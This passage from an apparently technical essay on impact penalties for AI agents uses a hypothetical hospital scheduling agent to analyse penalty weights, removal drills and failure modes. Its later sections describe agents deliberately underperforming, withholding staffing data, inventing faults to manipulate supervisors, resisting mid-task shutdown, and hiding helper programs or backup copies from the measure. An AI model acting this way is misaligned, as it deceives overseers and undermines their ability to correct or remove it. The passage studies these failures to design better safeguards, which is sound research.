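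The two colonoscopy studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is removed permanently. If so, much of the damage would come in the first weeks after removal. The hospital in Way A recovers similarly.

All these trials measure changes in individual skill while everything else stays the same. Nobody dismissed the mathematics teachers or scheduled so many colonoscopies that doctors needed the tool to keep up. The trials therefore miss the fallback damage caused by clerks leaving and procedures changing, which may be the larger part at the hospital.

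### Sudden withdrawals

When access to a tool stops without warning, the disruption reflects how organisations actually use it and what staff and procedures they have left to work without it. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for four weeks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose, so output probably recovered because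 many programmers had regained access to ChatGPT, not because they had learned to work without it in two days.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), published a year later by the same economists, studied more than 36,000 users and found a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The earlier study suggests a large removal cost, while this one suggests that the cost was negative for some people. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time of the ban, which was too early to reveal much lost skill.

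Outages are shorter, and users have less time to find a substitute. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. This shows that investors were relying on the tool, but not how much they lost, because some of the trades they skipped may have been bad ones. People can also wait out an outage of a few hours, and postponing an operation until the afternoon harms the patient far less than cancelling it.

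The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted longer, at 19 days, but there seems to be no published estimate of what its users lost. Companies that used the model could estimate their own losses by comparing their records of work finished before, during and after the suspension. Even a good estimate would cover a narrow case, because the model had only just launched, so few people can have depended on it yet, and those who did could switch to another model.

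Events like these can give a removal cost for a real organisation and a rough recovery time. They can't show how much of that cost is the loss of a useful service and how much is lost ability to work without the tool, because they don't show how the organisation would be doing had it never adopted it. If output falls by half when the tool is removed, the organisation may have lost an excellent service, or its people may have forgotten how to work without it.

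### Asking people what they would accept

Economists can also ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to give something up for a month. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) asked American adults this about generative AI. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, they report an average of $98 a month, or about $97 billion a year across all users. The method is useful for free tools, whose price doesn't measure their value.

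The answer mostly captures forgone service, although in principle it covers the whole removal cost, because users compare next month with the tool to next month without it. People know what the tool does for them, but unless they have recently worked without it, they may not know how much worse they have become at the work. Suppose the manager in Way A believes the planners are as good as ever. The manager then expects the theatres to fall from 162 to 100 if the agent is removed, so the hospital would accept payment worth 62 units a year. That payment equals the forgone service but leaves out the other 30 units of the removal cost, which the manager doesn't know about.

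The question also covers only a small loss, one person going without the tool for a month. That person can get help from colleagues who still have theirs, or postpone work until the tool returns. Neither would be possible if the whole hospital lost its agent for good, so adding up individual answers would understate the loss. But the answers could also be too high, because people tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and they lose nothing by naming a high figure when the question is hypothetical. Since the errors run in both directions, a survey is best used as a check on the service part alone.

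### What banks have to do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for each outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house, and test and review these plans. Their contracts must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a suitable transition period.

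UK regulators start with the customer, requiring banks and insurers to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each. This is the most disruption the firm could tolerate, expressed at least partly as a length of time. Firms then test whether they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects firms to plan separately for an orderly exit from a supplier and a "stressed" one, such as when the supplier collapses. The same distinction applies to removing the theatre agent with six weeks' notice or on a Monday morning.

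A hospital could use almost the same procedure. It would name the service (operations for patients who need them), set a limit (say, no urgent patient waits more than a day longer than doctors advise), and test whether the operating theatres stay within that limit without the agent. Unlike the classroom trials, this test can measure a fallback level and a recovery time for the whole organisation.

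But a bank passes if the service continues, no matter who or what provides it. A hospital in Way A with a rival vendor's agent on standby could pass every year while its planners lost their skills. The rules also don't require comparing the firm with how it would be doing had it never hired the supplier, so they leave fallback damage unmeasured. And managers set the tolerance themselves, so they may raise it if two days of cancelled operations comes to seem normal after a few years with the agent.

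### A removal drill for the theatres

The hospital can combine these methods in a planned drill. It switches off both copies of the agent for two weeks, and the planners run the theatres without a rival product. The hospital picks the dates at random from the ordinary weeks of the year and tells the planners only on the first morning, because the fallback level of 70 in Way A is for a shutdown without notice.

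To protect patients, the planners first rehearse on paper. They build the list for a past Monday and then receive that day's real emergencies one at a time. If they can't cope, the hospital should retrain them before it risks a live drill. During the live drill, a senior doctor checks urgent waits against the limit and can bring the agent back at once. Even if the agent returns early, the drill shows how long the hospital can manage without it.

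The agent has to be fully off, because tired planners facing a broken list would be tempted to use it. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

The hospital then needs a figure for each level.

- For the level with the agent running, staff score ordinary weeks from the same season, using patient records and not the agent's own reports. In Way A this gives an annual rate of 162.
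- For the fallback level, they score the drill itself and keep counting until the backlog has gone, because planners may put off difficult cases until the agent returns. This gives an annual rate of 40. Two weeks are too short to show the planners relearning the job, so the hospital also keeps the agent off in two theatres for a year. The rate there rises from 40 and averages 70 over the year.
- For the never-deployed level, they take the score from the year before the agent arrived, say 98, and add the improvement since then at similar hospitals that never bought an agent, say 2. This gives 100.

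The removal cost is then 162 − 70, or 92 units a year, of which 62 is forgone service and 30 is fallback damage.

The never-deployed figure is the weakest of the three because other hospitals may have hired more surgeons or treated easier patients, and after several years few may be left without an agent. The year-long test has a weakness too, since planners with only two theatres to run may relearn the job faster than planners who suddenly have all of them. A hospital that hasn't yet bought an agent can get a better estimate by keeping a few theatres off it from the beginning, as Bastani and colleagues did with their control group.

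Random variation also limits what the drill can detect. Suppose weekly scores, expressed as annual rates, have a standard deviation of 25. The average over two weeks then has a standard error of about 18, which is small enough to tell 40 from 100. To detect fallback damage of only 10 units, the hospital would want a standard error of about 5, which takes 25 drill weeks. A single drill can therefore reveal serious trouble but not the slow loss of a unit or so a month. Repeating the drill gives better evidence. It also gives the planners practice, so each drill moves the hospital a little towards Way B.

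The more a hospital depends on the agent, the more it loses during a drill. In Way A, the hospital loses about 4.7 units by running for two weeks at a rate of 40 instead of 162, compared with about 2.3 over the same two weeks in Way B. The hospitals that most need a drill will therefore be the most reluctant to hold one, and it is much easier to start drills in the agent's first year.

Designers can also use the results to correct the simulation behind the penalty. Before each drill, they run the simulation for those two weeks and record its forecast. If it predicts a rate of 90 and the planners manage 40, the simulated planners are far more capable than the real ones, and the penalty has been too small for the practice the agent takes away from the real planners.

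## Setting the strength of the penalty without stopping useful work

An agent that does nothing has a removal cost of zero, so a strong enough penalty on removal cost could make the theatre agent stop working altogether. Whether it stops depends partly on the penalty weight, λ.

Designers can calculate the effect for the four ways of running the theatres. Suppose the agent's task reward is the hospital's gain over 100, the level without an agent. The reward is then 62 units a year in Way A (the planners lose practice), 60 in Way B (they stay in practice), 50 in Way C (the agent also builds lasting tools) and 0 in Way D (the agent does nothing).

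### Which way of working each weight selects

If the penalty covers the whole removal cost, the agent's totals are:

- Way A: $62 - 92\lambda$
- Way B: $60 - 60\lambda$
- Way C: $50 - 35\lambda$
- Way D: $0$

Without a penalty, Way A scores 2 units more than Way B. Way A has the largest removal cost, so its total falls fastest as λ rises. Way B overtakes it at λ = 0.0625, where $32\lambda = 2$. Way C overtakes Way B at λ = 0.4, where $25\lambda = 10$. Above λ = $50/35$, or about 1.43, all three working options have negative totals, so the agent does best by doing nothing.

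If the penalty covers only fallback damage and gives no credit for improvements, Way A earns $62 - 30\lambda$ and the other ways keep their full task reward. Way B beats Way A whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $2/30$, or about 0.067. No weight stops the agent from working, because Way B earns 60 units without causing any fallback damage.

Now suppose Ways B and C are unavailable, perhaps because the hospital cannot hire planners to keep in practice. All useful work then causes damage, so a high enough weight stops the agent under either penalty. The table gives the weights at which the agent chooses each way.

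| Penalty covers | Ways available | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole removal cost | All four | Below 0.0625 | 0.0625 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.43 | Above 1.43 |
| Fallback damage only | All four | Below 0.067 | Above 0.067 | Never | Never |
| Whole removal cost | A and D | Below 0.67 | – | – | Above 0.67 |
| Fallback damage only | A and D | Below 2.07 | – | – | Above 2.07 |

Whether the penalty stops the agent from doing useful work therefore depends on which part of the removal cost it covers and on whether the agent has a low-damage way of working. A penalty can make the agent choose Way B only if the hospital makes Way B possible by keeping planners on staff and giving them lists to build.

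When Way B exists, a penalty on fallback damage also tolerates large errors. With λ = 1, the agent prefers Way B as long as the simulation finds more than 2 units of damage in Way A, so it would still choose Way B if the simulation found only 3 of the true 30 units. Overestimates matter only at high weights. In the earlier noisy-simulation example, a harmless action received an average penalty of 0.4 units. If that happened every month, Way B would lose $4.8\lambda$ a year, and the agent would stop working at weights above 12.5.

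### What the weight means

When the penalty covers the whole removal cost, designers can rearrange the agent's objective as follows:

$$(V_{\text{run}} - V_0) - \lambda(V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{fall}}) = (1-\lambda)V_{\text{run}} + \lambda V_{\text{fall}} - V_0$$

For λ between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the hospital's expected gain if people remove the agent at the start of the year with probability λ and otherwise keep it. A weight of 0.4 therefore makes the agent plan as if it had a 40% chance of removal. Designers could set λ to the chance of removal they want the hospital to be ready for. A hospital in Way A seldom removes its agent because removal would do so much harm, so designers should probably set λ higher than the removal rate they observe.

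At λ = 1, the value of the agent's service cancels out. The totals for the four ways are then −30, 0, 15 and 0, each equal to the fallback level minus 100. When λ is above 1, better service lowers the agent's total, so the agent prefers doing nothing to working in Way B.

A penalty on fallback damage never counts good service against the agent. Its weight, λ, corresponds to the odds of removal rather than the probability, so λ = 1 means an even chance. The thresholds of 0.67 and 2.07 in the table both represent a removal chance of about 67%, the first as a probability and the second as odds. If Way A is the only useful option and removal within the year is more likely than that, the hospital is better off without the agent, and the agent is right to refuse to work.

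These figures assume that the reward and the penalty use the same units. Lindner and colleagues point out that if they don't, λ must convert between them. If the agent earned 100 points for each unit of value to the hospital, designers would have to multiply every weight in the table by 100 to get the same behaviour.

The size of the available rewards matters too. Suppose the agent could take over several neighbouring hospitals' theatres, for a gain of 300 units and fallback damage of 100. With λ = 1 its total would be 200, far above the 60 it earns in Way B. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) recommends capping the task reward at a level the agent can easily approach, so that it cannot accept a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain. If the hospital set the cap at 60, the agent would choose Way B over both Way A and the takeover with any positive weight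 on fallback damage. However, it would then gain nothing from improvements beyond 60, including harmless ones.

### Irreversible work and half-finished work

Researchers check impact measures against small test cases in which the right behaviour is fairly clear. In one, a machine is given wheat and told to make white bread. It first has to grind the wheat into flour, which is irreversible. The machine should grind the wheat, or perhaps ask before doing so. Suppose the bread is worth 1 point and the measure gives grinding an impact of 0.4. At any penalty weight above 2.5, the machine leaves the wheat alone, and a weight that high would also rule out many other tasks with an irreversible step.

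A penalty on removal cost handles breadmaking more easily, because a change can be permanent without making people dependent on the machine. If someone switches the machine off after it has ground the wheat, people can bake bread from the flour themselves. Their fallback level, meaning how well they can reach their goals without the machine, is lower only for goals that need whole grain, such as sowing a field.

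In another, much harder test case, a system has built most of a nuclear power plant that will soon start running, but has not yet added the safety features. If the system does nothing more, the plant will release dangerous radiation, so the system should add them. But an impact measure that counts every change from a stepwise inaction baseline heavily penalizes adding them, because the result differs so much from what would happen if the system did nothing more.

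A penalty on fallback damage handles this moment better if it measures damage against a world where the system was never deployed, and cancels the penalty for damage the system repairs. People living beside a plant without safety features are worse off than if the system had never started, so the system reduces the damage by finishing the job. It is still hard to say whether the penalty should have let the system start.

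Many valuable projects go through a stage when stopping would be harmful. A patient can safely go home before an operation and, if all goes well, a few days after it, but not in the middle of it. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency* that a baseline in which the agent stops acting seems to lead to harm in any task that takes a sequence of actions and is dangerous to interrupt suddenly. A removal penalty has this problem whatever its baseline, because it measures what would happen if people stopped the agent now.

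Suppose the hospital asks the agent to move its theatre records to a new system. The move will bring 60 units of benefit over the next few years and cause no lasting damage. But for four months in the middle of the move, the records are split between two systems and only the agent can reconcile them. If people removed the agent during those months, the next year's fallback level would be 40 units lower. Designers could penalize the agent for this in several ways.

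| What designers charge for | Total charge | When the agent starts the move |
|---|---|---|
| All current damage, every month | $160\lambda$ | λ below 0.375 |
| Changes in damage, with refunds | 0 | At any weight |
| Expected damage, at a 1.25% chance of removal each month | 2 | Always |

If the penalty counts all current damage every month, the agent turns down a good project even at moderate weights. A weight of 0.5, for instance, amounts to assuming that the hospital has a one-in-three chance of losing the agent each month.

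With refunds, the agent incurs a penalty of $40\lambda$ when the risky stage begins and gets it back when the stage ends, so it has no reason to choose a slightly slower route that avoids the four risky months. Naiff and Goel describe a related penalty whose total likewise depends only on how the final state compares with the baseline. A pending refund also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown partway through the stage, since it loses the refund if it is stopped then. Refunds therefore work poorly for short, dangerous stages, although they worked well for slow damage such as lost practice.

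Charging for expected damage comes closest to what the hospital wants. The agent starts the move, but it would accept a delay costing up to 2 units to avoid the risky stage. But this requires a believable estimate of the chance of removal, and that chance will not stay at 1.25% if the agent turns out to be faulty. Even a project worth starting can weaken oversight for a few months. In Way B, the removal cost would rise from 60 to 100 during the move, so a manager who discovered 80 units of harm a year would keep an agent they would normally remove.

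Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a fixed period and designers compare the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. They think some short-term offsetting is acceptable and even desirable. With a six-month period, the agent could complete the records move without a penalty. But the comparison would not count the four months in which nobody could safely remove the agent, so the hospital would need to plan for those separately, for example by asking for stages at which the work can safely stop.

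### Loosening the penalty step by step

When Turner proposed attainable utility preservation in 2018, he suggested a way to avoid guessing the penalty weight λ. Designers start with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, weaken it in small steps, and stop as soon as the agent does something useful. In his version, they do this by raising an *impact budget*, measured in multiples of a tiny reference action such as making one paperclip. Raising the budget has the same effect as lowering λ.

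Turner argued that this works even if the task requires a large impact. The first plan to reach the goal will be the one that does so with the least impact, so it should not include unnecessary harm.

At the hospital, the procedure works well if all four ways are available. With a penalty on the whole removal cost, designers might start at λ = 3 and see no activity until they lower λ below 1.43. The agent then adopts Way C, which leaves the hospital with the highest fallback level of the four. With a penalty on fallback damage, the agent already works in Way B at λ = 3, so designers don't need to lower λ.

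If only Ways A and D are available, the first useful plan is Way A. As Turner's argument predicts, it has the smallest impact of any useful plan, but it still lowers the fallback level to 70. Designers might not notice the drop, because they would see a month of good lists after a long period of inactivity, and the planners would have lost only a unit of skill.

In the debate over Turner's proposal, a critic raised the related objection that a budget large enough for an agent to warn people of a natural disaster is also large enough for it to cause one. Turner replied that an agent with the goal of protecting people would gain nothing by causing a disaster. The critic answered that impact measures are meant for cases where a destructive action turns out to be a convenient way to reach the agent's goal. This seems right, because designers who could rule out such cases in advance would have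 less need for a penalty.

How far the weight drops at each step also matters. Armstrong and Levinstein considered lowering the weight from a very high value, but warned that the range of useful weights may be very small and hard to find safely, and that sometimes no safe range exists. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning and add that fixed-size steps can jump straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely. Other common tuning methods have the same problem.

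Suppose that besides Ways A and D, the agent could run only the one-third of theatres where it helps most, for a gain of 21 units and fallback damage of 10. With a penalty on fallback damage, the agent chooses this limited role only when λ is between 2.05 and 2.1. Designers who start at 3 and go down in steps of 0.5 see no activity at 2.5 and Way A at 2, so they miss the limited role. If the gain were 20, the agent would not choose the limited role at any λ, although a manager might well consider it a sensible compromise.

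Designers may also be tempted to keep lowering the penalty's weight after they should have stopped. Turner accepted another participant's point that the procedure invites greed. With a penalty on the whole removal cost, designers who stop at the first useful setting get 50 units of service from Way C. Lowering the weight to 0.3 would give them 60, and lowering it to 0.05 would give them 62. Each change improves the lists that everyone can see, while the harm appears only if the agent has to be removed.

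Lindner and colleagues recommend testing each version in increasingly realistic settings, including replays of past data and deliberately extreme situations. For the theatres, designers would loosen the penalty in simulation and check the chosen setting with a removal drill. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask people for feedback. If Way A were the only useful option, the agent could report that it cannot run the theatres without wearing down the planners' skill, and the hospital could decide whether to accept that or pay for Way B.

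These suggestions do not give designers a value for the weight. Two years later, Naiff and Goel still described starting with a high weight and lowering it, and they considered it an open problem to make the penalty a satisfactory constraint.

### Lost performance in experiments

Published experiments show how a stronger penalty affects an agent's ordinary work, although they tested penalties on side effects, not on removal cost. In gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues found that agents with a penalty weight $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the game, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. As in the bread problem, completing the task is itself the irreversible step. It changes everything the penalty tracks, so the agent's reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above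 1.

When the penalty's weight was small, side effects returned in the gridworld with the box. Turner and colleagues concluded that designers can "seemingly" lower the weight until the agent works effectively. However, two weaker variants of their method left the off switch alone only at weights above 1, where agents also stop finishing ordinary tasks, so no single weight made those variants both useful and safe to switch off.

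In SafeLife, the larger game with fragile green patterns, Turner and colleagues tried final penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the easy building task. At the default of 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and as the weight rose further it stopped moving entirely. The useful range was fairly narrow and well below the default of 0.67 in the gridworlds, which scale the penalty differently, so a weight that works for one agent may be useless for another.

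The agent also did better in an earlier set of runs on the same task, causing 28% of the side effects instead of about half. Its results varied with the randomly generated levels, so a weight tuned elsewhere may not give the same balance in a hospital's own theatres.

If the penalty's weight is too large during training, Turner and colleagues explain, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. They therefore raised the weight gradually from 0.001 to its final value, so that the agent first learned the task and then learned to do it with less damage. This is the reverse of Turner's loosening procedure. Starting with a weak penalty is reasonable in a game, where early mistakes harm nobody, but in a real hospital the agent would do damage while it was learning. Designers could combine the two procedures by tightening the penalty during training in a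 simulation, then loosening it from a strong setting when they choose the version to deploy.

The penalty also made some games longer. On the building task with more green cells, the penalized agent earned less reward than the agent without a penalty, and its games lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472. On the task where new cells appear at random, the penalized agent earned more reward, and its games were a third shorter. Turner and colleagues think the penalty may have helped the agent learn by giving it additional guidance. This is consistent with the hospital figures, because an agent that already plans perfectly cannot earn more task reward by also avoiding a penalty.

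The choice of measure affected performance as much as the weight did. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the tasks, this agent caused less damage than the one trained with attainable utility preservation but earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

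Better forecasting can make a penalty more restrictive even if nobody changes the weight. Lindner and colleagues argue that the incentive to do nothing grows as an agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions, because it finds more effects to avoid. If the hospital's vendor upgraded the agent, a weight that had worked for years might make it refuse routine changes to the lists. Designers would need to retune the weight after each major upgrade.

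Lost performance also affects whether developers use a penalty at all. Turner and colleagues warn that if the penalty reduces performance on the main task, developers may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage. At the hospital, a vendor loses about 3% of the task reward by moving from Way A to Way B, but 19% by moving to Way C. A vendor with competitors is therefore more likely to accept a penalty on fallback damage, which requires only Way B, than a strong penalty on the whole removal cost.

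## How the penalty misfires and how to detect it

If the hospital dismisses its planners because the agent in Way B works so well, the agent receives a penalty for 30 units of fallback damage under the never-deployed baseline and no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. Either baseline can make the agent behave badly.

If designers penalize the agent when managers dismiss the planners, the agent gains by preventing the dismissal. It might withhold the staffing figures that managers need, or hide how good it is. Suppose the managers have a 50% chance of dismissing the planners if the agent delivers its full 60 units of service, but only a 10% chance if it delivers 50. By working below its ability, the agent loses 10 units of reward but lowers the expected damage from 15 units to 3. At any penalty weight above 10/12, or about 0.83, this gives the agent a higher total score. Patients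 get worse lists, and the managers base their decision on a false picture of the agent.

If designers don't penalize the agent for the dismissal, it has no reason to avoid encouraging it and may even gain from it. Without planners to consult, the agent might pack the lists a little more tightly and earn 2 more units a year. It could therefore send managers frequent and possibly accurate reports on how little the planners now do.

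### Responsibility for what people choose

Impact measures in general have this problem. Turner (2018), in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, calls an agent *clingy* if it avoids certain effects and stops other people from causing them. In his example, an agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. The person could break the vase only because the agent had moved it, so a measure that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing penalizes the agent for the person's decision.

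Turner's remedy repeats the comparison on each turn. An effect counts only if it would happen if the agent took this turn's action and then stopped, would not happen if the agent stayed idle from this turn on, and actually happens. The last condition matters when an agent pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. The vase would break if the agent stopped after the push, but this effect isn't counted because the agent catches the vase.

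Turner concluded that this remedy solves clinginess, but that the impact measure becomes useless if the agent can manipulate people. If the agent isn't penalized for people's actions, it can threaten or coerce them into doing the harm, but if it is penalized for everything they do, it has an incentive to restrict them. He saw no value-free way to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action is merely followed by someone breaking a vase for their own reasons.

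A commenter doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to restrict them, because restricting people is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without strongly encouraging the agent to undo its own effects. The commenter's reasoning does not apply to a penalty on fallback damage. An agent that withholds staffing figures leaves the planners as capable as before, so the obstruction adds nothing to the penalty.

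Several standard tests examine this trade-off. In one, a robot folding laundry should let its owner eat sushi in the next room. In another, *coercing impact*, an agent should make a good sandwich rather than release microscopic robots that eat the world for a slightly higher score. It also should not talk people into building the robots for it. Most published methods pass both tests, so the trade-off is not absolute.

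*Supervisor manipulation* is a harder case. An agent receives one task a day, and one evening it works out that tomorrow's task will be to start an ice age. It can wait, or it can manipulate its supervisor into asking it to set the table instead. The researcher who collected these cases believed that every published method, in its default form, fails this one. A reader objected that most measures with a stepwise inaction baseline should pass. The researcher first answered that an idle agent would ignore the order, so the agent could avoid a large impact penalty by getting the order changed. The researcher then withdrew this answer, because stepwise measures often calculate both forecasts, with and without the current action, as if the agent stays idle afterwards. The ice age then happens in neither forecast, so manipulating the supervisor would not reduce the penalty.

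That is right about the penalty for tonight's action, but an agent that plans ahead also expects to earn something tomorrow. If the penalties for the ice age would exceed what it earns, the agent will do nothing and earn nothing, whereas it could set the table for a reward with almost no penalty. It still gains by changing the order.

The theatre agent could face the same choice. Suppose it predicts that the manager will ask it to take over all emergency rescheduling, which would cause 40 units of fallback damage. It could explain that nobody else would then be able to handle emergencies, or it could invent a technical fault. Both would save the agent the same penalty, even though the explanation is useful advice and the invented fault is manipulation.

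Designers could divide the responsibility between the agent and the managers. Turner had a hunch that a better measure might use some equivalent of the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could join. The dismissal requires both a capable agent and managers willing to rely on it, and neither causes a loss alone. The agent adds 30 units if it joins last and none if it joins first, so its share is 15. If the penalty is based on that share, the agent gains by working below its ability only at weights above 1.67. But it loses nothing by withholding a staffing report, so it still gains from that at any positive weight.

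The hospital can therefore help most by having someone other than the agent compile the staffing figures and advise on dismissals. An agent that only builds lists has few ways to influence the decision except through the quality of its work, and it would have to give up reward to use that one. Penalizing it for reliance with a moderate weight then seems reasonable.

### Backup agents

An agent can also lower its penalty without lowering the real cost of removing it. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, noticed how this can happen when two agents share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each compares its work with what would happen if it were idle and finds almost no difference, so it registers almost no impact, even though the two together may have an enormous one. An agent could get the same result by building its own backup.

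The flaw applies fully to removal cost, because removing one of two copies barely affects the hospital. At a penalty weight of 1, an agent in Way A that persuades the hospital to install a second copy avoids 30 units of penalty a year while the planners keep losing practice. Designers can fix this by simulating the removal of every copy at once.

It is harder to exclude replacements that do not exist yet. In the comments on his post, Turner pointed out that if an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another variant. A reader of his later proposal, non-obstruction, noted that if people would keep replacing an idle AI with similar ones, they appear to do about equally well with or without the first AI.

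If the hospital had not bought this agent, it would probably have bought one from a rival company, and its planners would have lost practice anyway. Taken literally, the never-deployed level is then 70, so Way A counts as causing no damage.

Turner replied that designers should interpret the comparison reasonably and ask what people could achieve by their own power, perhaps over a month. For the hospital, this means defining the never-deployed level as the one with no such agent from any vendor, which restores the figure of 100. A month is too short here, because the planners need about nine months to relearn the job. Another participant objected that it is easy to describe a world without this particular system but hard to describe one in which no powerful system ever exists. The objection is serious for humanity as a whole, but it matters less for operating theatres as long as some hospitals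 still run without an agent and designers can measure how well they do.

### Helpers that escape the measure

An agent might build a helper with different instructions instead of a copy of itself. Armstrong argued that this could defeat attainable utility preservation and illustrated the argument with a two-button gridworld. The agent earns its task reward when any robot steps on the blue button. The designers also track one auxiliary goal, reaching the red button, and penalize the agent for changing how well it could achieve that goal.

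The agent has the parts for a second robot beside it. Assembling them does not change how quickly the agent could reach the red button, so the agent incurs no penalty. It programs the second robot to watch what the agent does next. If the agent heads for the red button by the best route, the second robot will help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's score on that goal unchanged. If the agent does anything else, the second robot is free to do whatever the agent wanted done. The agent then stands still forever. Standing still never incurs a penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline, so the penalty does not limit what the second robot does.

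The trick works because the auxiliary score depends on what would happen if the agent pursued the red button, which it never does. Armstrong got mixed results when he compared the agent with one that had been idle from the start. In one layout, the agent needs 28 moves to reach the blue button without getting closer to the red one than where it started, while a helper can go straight to the blue button in 9. The agent must give up control of the helper, because an obedient helper near the red button would increase the agent's ability to have that button pressed. Penalties for *losing* ability worked better. In a layout where the agent has to give its legs to the helper, the agent can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty.

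Turner suggested a variant that tracks the agent's own task reward instead of separate auxiliary goals. A helper that kept this reward constant would also prevent the agent from doing better at its task, so the agent would have little reason to build one. A critic replied that this variant cannot prevent side effects even in principle, which gives up much of what an impact measure is for. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a corrigibility guarantee that extends to agents that create other agents. His design includes a form of attainable utility preservation as only one of five separate objectives, so the proof does not show that an impact penalty alone would withstand Armstrong's helper.

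Armstrong's exact trick does not work against a penalty on removal cost. The penalty tracks what people can do without the agent, and the agent standing still does not keep the planners in practice. A cruder version does work. Suppose the agent in Way A writes a program on the hospital's server that takes over the lists whenever the agent is off, delivering 140 units a year. Designers who simulate switching off only the agent find a fallback level of 140 and no damage. But managers who distrust the agent will also distrust a program it wrote, and with both off, the hospital delivers only 70.

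Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown already requires helper programs to stop, but it is hard to decide what counts as a helper. In another version of his example, Armstrong replaced the second robot with a rolling boulder to show that an agent can get the same result with something that makes no decisions. At the hospital, the record of operation times in Way C is also something the agent made, and designers want it to make that record.

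Designers could handle this by simulating the agent's removal twice, once with everything it made still in use and once without any of it. In Way C, the level falls from 115 to 100, so the planning office still works without the agent's tools. With the hidden program, it falls from 140 to 70, so the program conceals that the office no longer works on its own. Designers could base the penalty on the lower figure and give credit only for tools that the planners can check and operate themselves.

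### Cancelling the benefit

An AI penalized for every way the world differs from how it would be without the AI could cure cancer, then reduce its penalty by causing enough other deaths to bring the death rate back up. In a milder example, an AI paints a car pink and then tricks the owner into not noticing. Lindner and colleagues attribute this kind of offsetting to designers rewarding completion of the task but not its consequences, even though the consequences are often the reason for doing it. The agent is then penalized for those consequences but not rewarded for them.

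A penalty on fallback damage that ignores improvements avoids this flaw, because better care while the agent runs doesn't reduce what people can do without it. A penalty on the whole removal cost has the flaw because it penalizes service. If the reward covers all of the service, the agent still gains by providing it at weights below 1. Suppose instead that the reward counts only completed operations, which account for 45 of the 60 units in Way B. The other 15 units come from telling patients their dates early, so that they can arrange care at home. The agent gets no reward for those 15 units and a penalty of $15\lambda$, so at any positive weight it gains by announcing the dates late.

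Lindner and colleagues propose using a diagram of causes and effects to decide which of its effects an agent may undo. The agent may not interfere with anything that follows from reaching the goal, but it may undo its other effects. This works for tasks with a definite goal, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks like scheduling, where rewards arrive throughout. Even with a definite goal, the rule could protect too many effects. If an AI paints a car pink with microscopic machines that copy themselves, their spread also follows from the car being pink, so the AI would not be allowed to stop it.

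Another proposal restarts the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, which removes its reason to undo the work it was just rewarded for. The theatre agent earns points after every operation, so its baseline would restart several times a day, and the penalty would no longer count the practice the planners had already lost. It is simpler to reward the agent for the whole service, as far as the hospital can measure it.

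An agent may also withhold advice. Suppose it discovers that the planners should train less on routine lists and more on emergencies, which would raise the fallback level for emergencies by 20 units and lower the level for routine lists by 1. If the penalty counts only decreases, the agent is penalized for the 1-unit drop and gets no credit for the 20-unit gain, so it scores better by keeping quiet. A critic of non-obstruction raised the same problem and, after a discussion with Turner, accepted a small margin as a remedy for the likely cases. With such a margin, the AI might have to leave people able to achieve at least 98% of what they otherwise could on each goal.

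That margin would remove the penalty for the advice if the baseline were the never-deployed level of 100. It would be dangerous with a stepwise baseline, however. The planners in Way A lose 1 unit a month, so each loss would fall within the margin, and the agent could take them from 100 to 70 without incurring a penalty.

### Damage after the forecast ends

If designers simulate only the next twelve months, the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing actions whose damage appears later. Suppose it needs more theatre time and can cancel either the planners' weekly practice, which would lower the fallback level after six months, or the course for new planners, which would lower it by the same amount after fourteen. The agent will cancel the course because the simulation ends before that damage appears.

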